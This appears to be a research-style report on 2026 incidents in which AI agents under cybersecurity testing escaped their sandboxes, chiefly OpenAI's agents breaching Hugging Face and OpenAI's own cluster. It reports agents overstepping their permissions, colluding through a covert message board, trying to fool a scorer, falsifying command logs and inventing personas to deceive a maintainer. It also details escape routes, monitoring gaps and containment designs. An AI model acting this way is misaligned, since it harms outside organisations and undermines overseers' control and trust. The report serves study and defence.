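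Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let the sandboxes download packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and until early July many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential. An agent that could misuse Artifactory could therefore reach the internet, and other agents could see a file it left there. Some research runs could also reach websites through a separate OpenAI service called WebCache.

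### The machines the agents gained

| Date | Resource | Owner | Permission used | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Two small web applications | Hugging Face, under two users' accounts | Users' access tokens that anyone could find online | A block on creating things on outside sites through WebCache |
| 26 June to 5 July | Control of the Artifactory server | OpenAI | The shared credential, which a flaw turned into an administrator's | A separate, narrow credential for each run |
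| 9 July | A container | A Modal customer | None needed | A login on the customer's application |
| 11 to 12 July | Code on 41 workers, and new pods in two connected clusters | Hugging Face | Exposed user tokens, then the workers' own identities | Isolation for processing uploaded data, and narrower identities |
| 19 July | Cluster administration, a privileged pod and public load balancers | OpenAI | A stolen signing key, then stored cloud credentials | Removal of the key, a software update, and a ban on public load balancers |

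On 26 May, agents were looking for a file they couldn't reach. They found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used one to launch a proxy on Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting service. The proxy passed web requests on to other sites. Five minutes after deploying it, the agents used it to search Google for the file, and 14 minutes later they deployed a second proxy under another user's account.

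This is a simple form of self-provisioned compute. The tokens were valid and Spaces is meant for hosting small applications, so the agents didn't have to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that these proxies contributed to the July attack.

The Modal container was more useful. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer was running CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym, as an application designed to run code submitted by anyone on the internet. Modal adds that customers can accept requests without authentication, but this is never the default. An OpenAI agent came across the application while searching for ExploitGym solutions. It found none, but within 12 hours of running their first command, agents had an interactive session with full control of the container.

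The agents already had internet access through Artifactory. The container was useful to them mostly for its place on the network, so a limit on GPUs or spending would have made no difference. On 10 July, Hugging Face rejected some agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, but agents could send requests through the container instead. Two days later, they connected the container to Hugging Face's private company network, which let them reach code repositories closed to outsiders.

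The agents then moved on to Hugging Face's own machines. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, all with permission to upload data. Hugging Face's workers automatically process the datasets that users upload. Early on 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset that made a worker disclose production credentials, and by about 16:00 UTC the agents could run commands on the workers.

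Each worker had a service identity, and at least one identity had far more access than a machine that handles strangers' files should have. An agent used it to obtain a credential for the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. Early on 12 July, agents created a pod with access to its host machine in one connected cluster, and a pod in another. In under 13 hours, they had gone from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

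Restricted permissions on another worker's identity limited the damage. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained the temporary credentials of the worker's host machine, but could use them to read information only about that machine and its pod. Its attempts to list the rest of the cluster and read the cluster's secrets failed.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. OpenAI later added that agents had downloaded four private code repositories.

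After Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, agents concentrated on OpenAI's own systems. That day they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' access tokens, and a copy remained in a part of Artifactory that agents could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate run that used a different internal model found the key and made themselves administrators again.

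Agents also used a publicly known flaw that day to escape an Artifactory container and take control of the machine running it. They gained administrator rights over the research cluster and created a pod with access to its host. They read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud and used cloud credentials to create the public load balancers. OpenAI blocked the creation of such load balancers the next day, but a deny policy could have blocked it from the start.

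As far as OpenAI knows, the agents never opened an account, although several tried to at Hugging Face on 10 July. The agents in METR's 2023 tests had also failed to open accounts. By 2026, agents could find other people's credentials online instead. OpenAI (2026) counted four outside accounts that agents used during the Hugging Face incident, one to relay traffic, another to store data and two only to read. Identity checks at sign-up would not have stopped this, because the accounts' real owners had presumably already passed them.

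### A collective without a parent

No parent agent created the group that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched each agent separately to work alone, and the agents found one another through Artifactory.

The first known request for help dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking for a protein database file it couldn't reach: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI erased these notes when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, but agents soon discovered that they could still leave messages there in folder names.

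Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, so only a small minority used the board. But Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that were already on the board when the attack gathered pace, and over 90% of them took part.

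Limits like OpenClaw's on sub-agents wouldn't have restrained this group. Each of the 1,200 agents was at the top of its own tree, so they could cooperate without any of them starting another.

The agents delegated work through messages instead. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and this successor began assigning work to the others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work traceable to it. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks.

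An agent could therefore gain inference compute by asking other agents for help. OpenAI gave each agent its own reasoning budget, so an agent that persuaded ten others to work on its problem could draw on ten more budgets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as pooling computing power across separate evaluations. A shared budget like Docker's wouldn't have helped, because it covers only the agents within one run.

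The collective was often disorganised. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began signing their messages cryptographically. That day, 19 agents sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

OpenAI believes that its training contributed to the collaboration. It trains its leading models to work with sub-agents through an official collaboration tool, and this training rewards them for cooperating. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning from one training run that contributed to the internal research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data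 with other agents, rose sharply.

This explanation is plausible, but a review of past reasoning can't establish the cause. The behaviour might have increased during training even without the collaboration tool, because agents that shared answers could score higher. OpenAI could test its explanation by training a similar model without the tool and comparing the two.

### Alerts that did not stop the runs

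OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

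The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and software that let agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new runs, and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents were communicating. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

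Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and their wording differs slightly. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the shorter account it uses "should have". "Should have" seems fairer, since responders already knew on 27 June that agents were using a shared server to communicate and to reach other systems.

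Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's permissions. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents stole credentials and read the 956 secrets, took control of the machine beneath Artifactory, and created a privileged pod and a new administrator account. The alert came early enough to prevent all of this, but like a budget alert, it relied on people to respond.

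On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the intrusion.

Responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, in addition to the six pods and 22 administrator accounts mentioned earlier. A search for unexpected machines would have found the pods but missed nearly everything else the agents left behind. OpenAI also began rebuilding the compromised cluster, and its later remedies included much wider monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before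 the breach of Hugging Face.

### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

On 21 July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym." Later evidence supports the link to this test but indicates that the models' motive was more complicated than stealing answers.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that set. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

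Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, but ExploitGym's scorer checked only the flag, so models may have solved some of those targets by another route. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. A way to report a task as impossible might have kept some agents off it.

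Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. Most didn't simply submit it, because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to deceive this check. OpenAI's version didn't include one, so the calculated flag would have earned a perfect score.

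Many attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how this scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The categories overlap:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

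About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and an agent looking for earlier attempts might also have been looking for clues about the scorer.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

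### Whether the model left OpenAI

Neither report describes an agent running OpenAI's models outside OpenAI's systems. The agents gained a lot of computing power elsewhere for running tools, but on the available evidence the models stayed on OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI's detailed list of events includes stolen code, data and credentials but no model weights.

The way the attack faded supports this. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents' runs at OpenAI ended together, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. The attack's 11 most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day, and activity on the board fell sharply. If one of those coordinators had started a copy of itself elsewhere, the copy could have carried on.

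The evidence is weaker for the following week. Wijk and colleagues' review stopped at 13 July, six days before agents became administrators of OpenAI's cluster. None of their 12 searches of the transcripts was designed to find copied weights or models running elsewhere. Agents had also collected dozens of keys to other companies' services from Hugging Face. Some of those keys might have given access to hosted models, but neither report mentions an agent using one that way. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys that protect them, which was sensible whether or not anyone had copied the weights.

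The collective doesn't neatly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI knew the agents were running and had permitted this, but it didn't know that hundreds of them had organised a joint project. A register of approved jobs would have listed all of these agents as legitimate.

### The investigators' access

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI let them examine the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the narrower dates of 7 to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts came from those days.

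These dates excluded the first message board in May and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. The agreement also ruled out assessing OpenAI's safeguards and response, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether agents might have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't question the internal research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

The investigators' first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Between visits, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, which the investigators estimate brought their coverage to a little over 90% of agents' activity on the message board in the period. Their figures for the size of the collective are therefore fairly reliable.

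The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for many of their findings about the agents' reasons. Individual transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read. The model made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. Every falsification the investigators found was a small test, but they couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to spot.

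OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Some readers objected that a company under investigation shouldn't set such terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US officials have when they investigate transport accidents.

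### Warning shot or overzealous test-taking

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has given a more alarming personal interpretation. Six months earlier, the known cases of cheating were simpler, such as single agents editing the tests that checked their code. Cotra judges the incident to be more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover. Cotra thinks that by about February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. Such a deployment could then disable the company's monitoring, draw in newer models and gradually take control of how the company develops AI.

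Others think the agents were trying much too hard to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and described it as exploring, with some caution, what it could do. A similar argument is that an agent doesn't need to want power to communicate, hide information or fool a scorer, because all three are useful for finishing a hard task. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but also reports that agents in ExploitGym can be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

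The narrower reading fits the agents' deceptions better, since the agents worked hard to fool an automated scorer but rarely thought about hiding from people. It is a weaker explanation for why agents sacrificed their own tasks to help others. Many of them believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose, but at least one gave up a very large remaining budget. Training that rewarded cooperation could explain these sacrifices even if the agents had no long-term plan.

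Cotra's forecast depends on agents becoming able to hide from people who are looking for them, which this incident hardly tested. METR had concluded in May that a rogue deployment wouldn't survive a high-priority effort to shut it down, and once OpenAI made such an effort on 20 July, the known activity ended. The earlier weeks are less reassuring, because agents first used a message board on 12 May and rebuilt it within three days of losing it, without seriously trying to hide it from OpenAI's staff.

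## Other escapes disclosed in 2026 and the dispute over their cause

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its test records for agents that had reached the internet. By early August, Anthropic, UK AISI and Meta had all reported agents acting against outside systems, and a security company had reported a milder case with a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Most of these agents already had a route to the internet and did not need to break out, but some still took over machines or opened accounts that nobody had approved.

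### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

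In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and user data, and in one run it deleted a user's account, but Anthropic doesn't report that the model took over or created a machine.

An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model scanned about 9,000 others for a substitute. It broke into another company's systems and installed a script for controlling them remotely. In its reasoning, it argued that taking over exposed cloud infrastructure was a legitimate part of the challenge, though Anthropic's description of the attack mentions no new cloud resources.

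Claude Mythos 5 opened accounts so that it could upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency and tried payment credentials to buy a number, but failed. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. METR's agents had given up at similar obstacles in 2023.

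The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside machines. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of the machines leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter that company's live database. The agent also held accounts that its operator didn't know about.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but the command failed each time. It also gained administrator access to an outside machine and changed the settings to make the machine easier to enter. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

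### UK AISI, Meta and Moonshot

UK AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of two hacking exercises with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a public project on GitHub, then invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

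The *Incident Report* describes agents creating GitHub accounts, but not creating or taking over any server. One agent left instructions for reusing the accounts, which later agents found and followed. The accounts had become orphaned resources. UK AISI noticed only when an agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute then stopped every run within about an hour.

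A publicity stunt is unlikely in this case, because GitHub helped UK AISI remove what the agents had left behind and confirmed that they had broken its terms of service. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a stunt.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Mann adds in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed the company's internal systems. It isn't clear whether the model controlled a machine there.

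Of the models that escaped, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did the least. Frontier Security, an American company, tested it with free sandbox software from UK AISI. The network settings allowed some outside connections, including to GitHub, where the model found the answer to its task. According to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, it didn't hack anyone, and there is no sign that it took any compute. But anyone can use Kimi K3, while the other developers' models were unreleased or had safeguards switched off.

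### The case that ordinary security would have sufficed

The argument over Kimi K3 was a small version of the wider dispute. Frontier's chief executive said his company had found a leak in the sandbox, but that the model had also exploited it. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports UK AISI's reply that users of its software are responsible for their own settings.

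In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents more on the test set-up and operational mistakes than on the models' alignment. Claude had found the connection open and used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Irregular's own review blamed "human oversight". However, Irregular also defended internet access as necessary for testing a model fully.

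Experiments that Anthropic ran afterwards provide better evidence for this view. Researchers restarted saved runs at chosen points and changed what the model saw. When they offered the internal research model a way to end a broken task without penalty, it took the offer every time within four turns of losing its target. When they added a note that access was prohibited, Opus 4.7 left the real company alone in every trial. None of the original prompts had specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, and UK AISI hadn't told its agents what they were forbidden to do online.

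### The case that the models crossed a boundary they recognised

Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real in all four of its runs and continued each time. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was simulated. Anthropic initially accepted that explanation, but concluded in September that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that its behaviour had been reckless.

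The change of mind rested partly on a comparison with separate copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic showed these copies the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its actions.

Just before the model committed to its plan, researchers also added signs that PyPI was real. The share of trials in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of trials either way. It seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission, since only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of trials.

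Those who expect better configuration only to delay the problem can also cite OpenAI's sandboxes, which had no direct internet access but which agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. UK AISI's results also weaken the claim that faulty tasks caused the behaviour. Some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents misbehaved even in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

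More capable models don't necessarily cross boundaries more often. Anthropic simulated coding jobs that an agent couldn't finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, but the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. In a simulated hacking exercise, however, Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 did so only in runs where it said the environment was fake. It was right, so these results are an uncertain guide to what it would do to a real company.

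### What the rates and the shared contractor add

The rates that Anthropic and UK AISI reported look very different:

| Runs reviewed | Runs with unauthorised access or action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| UK AISI, all models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| UK AISI, five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

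UK AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, apparently mostly because all of UK AISI's agents had internet access. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude might have obtained access, including many in which it probably had no working route. The counts also differ because UK AISI included failed attempts. The gap supports the view that configuration matters a great deal, but it is almost no evidence of whose models are safer.

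Within UK AISI's test, configuration can't easily explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved so much more often than the other models, all of which had internet access. But the figures are small, and the runs weren't independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left. The other five models had no cases in 44 runs, but their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%.

UK AISI had separately measured a broader kind of misbehaviour, cheating on hacking tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that all five frontier models in that study tried to cheat, in 8% to 14% of runs, which UK AISI considers a lower bound. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than its intended target in about half of its cheating runs. Such behaviour was therefore not limited to one developer's models or one contractor's tests.

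Irregular was involved in five of the incidents (Anthropic's four and Meta's one), so they are not five independent failures of containment. Fixing one contractor's environments might have prevented all of them. But Irregular's mistakes can't explain the OpenAI or UK AISI cases. They also don't explain why models from two developers attacked outsiders when they had the chance. Judging how typical those attacks were would require the number of runs at Irregular in which a model had the same open connection and left outsiders alone.

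### OpenAI's production-harness comparison

OpenAI tested a different kind of configuration, the model's harness and instructions. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. With the harness and instructions that Codex customers get, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the short, generic instructions that OpenAI uses to test research models. This is consistent with the more than 100-fold drop that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT.

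This is good evidence that the behaviour isn't fixed in a model's weights. A user of Codex or ChatGPT probably faces a much lower risk than the July tests suggest. But OpenAI describes the Codex experiments as preliminary, says only that the rate "can" fall this far, and gives the ratio without the underlying rates. If the original rate were 20%, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or about 20 compromises in 10,000 runs. In July, agents passed credentials to one another, so a single success could help hundreds of them.

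The comparison also changed the harness and the instructions together, so it can't show which mattered more. Codex's instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, but unlike a firewall, an instruction works only if the model follows it. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of trials when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Instructions present from the start may remain effective for longer, because the model reads them before choosing a plan. Testing this would require runs as long as Anthropic's incidents, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

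The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations. Poor configuration mostly accounts for how the agents reached outsiders, and the models' training and instructions account for what they did next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly blames operational security, the models' reasoning and the models' willingness to cause harm for a narrow task. Ordinary security would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but it would have been less reliable against agents that can find previously unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did.

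### Why the counts give no rate for ordinary use

The law firm Lowenstein cautioned after Anthropic's July report that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern." Several more followed, but they don't show how often agents misbehave, because the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's first search missed a case, and two of the organisations that Claude had entered hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

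Nearly all the known cases also come from hacking tests with safeguards switched off. Anthropic points out that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. An agent updating a spreadsheet has less reason to attack anyone, although it may have more valuable credentials.

A single outcome can be misleading. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its internal research model had stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of trials.

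A useful rate for ordinary deployments would start with the runs in which an agent had both an opportunity to cross a boundary, such as a working credential or an open network connection, and a reason to do so, such as a task it couldn't finish within its limits. Reviewers would need to randomly sample these runs, count those in which the agent exceeded its authority, and estimate how many such cases they had missed.

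Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a month, and 1% of them meet both conditions. At UK AISI's overall rate, agents would overstep in about 820 of those 10,000 sessions, or about 8 at a hundredth of that rate. Dividing either figure by all million sessions would make it look tiny, and the resulting rate would fall whenever the company gave its agents more easy work. The sample would also have to be large. If reviewers found no cases in 3,000 qualifying sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10 cases a month.

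The relevant runs for self-provisioned compute are those in which an agent could have created or taken over a machine. An operator could count unauthorised machines in its own accounts by comparing the control plane's record of new machines with the tasks it had approved. That record would not include machines that agents took from strangers, so the operator would also have to search the agents' transcripts for them.

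## Isolation and shutdown after the incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a package store they had permission to use, and OpenAI took until 29 July to find and stop every version of the model most responsible. Developers have since had to work on building sandboxes that hold more capable agents and on stopping agents completely when a sandbox fails.

### What a sandbox shares with its host

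Containers share the most with their host, including its kernel. A kernel flaw let OpenAI's agents escape an Artifactory container on 19 July.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel but shares the hypervisor with its neighbours, and it usually relies on host software that imitates a disk and a network card. An agent that takes over the microVM's kernel therefore controls only the microVM, unless it finds a second flaw. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, and the agent got out only by going through Artifactory.

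A hardware-protected environment, or confidential virtual machine, shares even less. The processor hides the machine's memory from the host's operating system and hypervisor, although the host still supplies the memory and decides when the machine runs. The machine still shares the processor and a small layer of trusted firmware.

Chip makers designed this protection for customers who don't trust their cloud provider, so it shields a program from whoever runs the machine, which is the opposite of what a sandbox does. An agent running under this protection would be harder for its operator to inspect and could still reach anything the network allowed. The protection is more useful for the program that guards the agent.

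### Limits the agent has no power to change

Even a strong sandbox gives little protection if the agent can edit its rules. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* treats the model as an untrusted user. An operating system would enforce such a user's limits from a privilege level that the user's programs can't reach. But all four open-source agents in the study checked file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could switch off the check. Written security instructions are weaker still, because later text can override them.

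An operator should place each limit on the agent where it cannot be changed with the agent's own credentials or any it might steal. An agent that becomes an administrator on its virtual machine can change a firewall running there, but it cannot change one at the network gateway unless it obtains a cloud credential that can edit the gateway.

OpenAI's systems failed the test twice in July. The cloud credentials that agents stole carried permission to open new entry points into the network, and Artifactory stored its signing key on the server it protected.

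### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August report lists nearly all of its remedies as "changes made", but several were unfinished.

| Remedy | State on 26 August 2026 | Later news |
|---|---|---|
| No shared Artifactory login | Done for new runs by 6 July; OpenAI later removed Artifactory from these sandboxes | |
| A microVM for every research sandbox | Required since 20 July | Test agents escaped hardened virtual machines (October) |
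| Block on internet-facing load balancers | Done on 20 July | |
| Two separate network layers, at the sandbox and at the cluster | In place for high-risk code; wider limits on outbound traffic still under way | Offline training environments (October) |
| Monitoring of control-plane activity | Under construction | |
| Shutdown by type of workload, agent or test | In development | Control Room (November) |
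| 30-minute escalation rule | In force for staff; automatic shutdown if nobody answers still in development | Automatic stop if a model reaches the internet (November) |

Under its escalation rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The whole process should take at most about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

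Under the rule, staff can now let a run continue only if the alert was a false alarm. The decision on 27 June to let ExploitGym continue would break this rule if the alert was serious enough to page anyone.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments and a large test in which OpenAI's strongest models attacked them. The models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. These results fit an earlier warning from METR's Ajeya Cotra, who said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that relying only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. Developers can also use more capable agents to find holes first, as OpenAI did, but they have to find every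 hole.

Control Room followed on 9 November. OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes it as a way to track and stop AI workloads, so it is probably the shutdown tool that was in development in August. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, so nearly all the delay comes from people deciding whether to give the instruction. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools.

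These changes have slowed OpenAI's research. OpenAI accepted in its first statement in July that the new controls would come "at the cost of research velocity". By mid-August it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning for models meant for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run was on hold, and many other workloads were delayed until they met the tougher security standard. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which would add further delay.

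### Whether the new monitoring would have paged anyone in time

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to tamper with logs, but OpenAI saw no attempt that altered the records its monitors read.

Even if OpenAI's claim is true, the page could have come after agents took control of the Modal customer's container. Hugging Face's servers first disclosed credentials at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so a page more than a day earlier could have come as late as the early hours of 10 July. By then, agents had controlled the container for several hours.

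While reviewing old runs, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, its success on the July records is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. In a better test, outsiders would plant misbehaviour that the monitor's developers hadn't seen.

OpenAI gives no rate of false alarms either. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 runs a day and wrongly pages staff for one run in every thousand. That makes 100 false alarms a day, or 50 hours of investigation if each takes the full half-hour. The staff would either pause a lot of legitimate work or start dismissing alerts quickly.

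A check before each action would depend less on whether someone is awake to respond. Codex has one called auto-review, in which a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions and can block them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested from the incident.

### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule about authority more strictly than any of these remedies. The design, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, gives each agent two confidential virtual machines. The agent runs in one with its tools and sub-agents, while the other, the Airlock machine, holds the policies, the real credentials and the log. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own, so every file and every message to the outside must pass through the Airlock machine.

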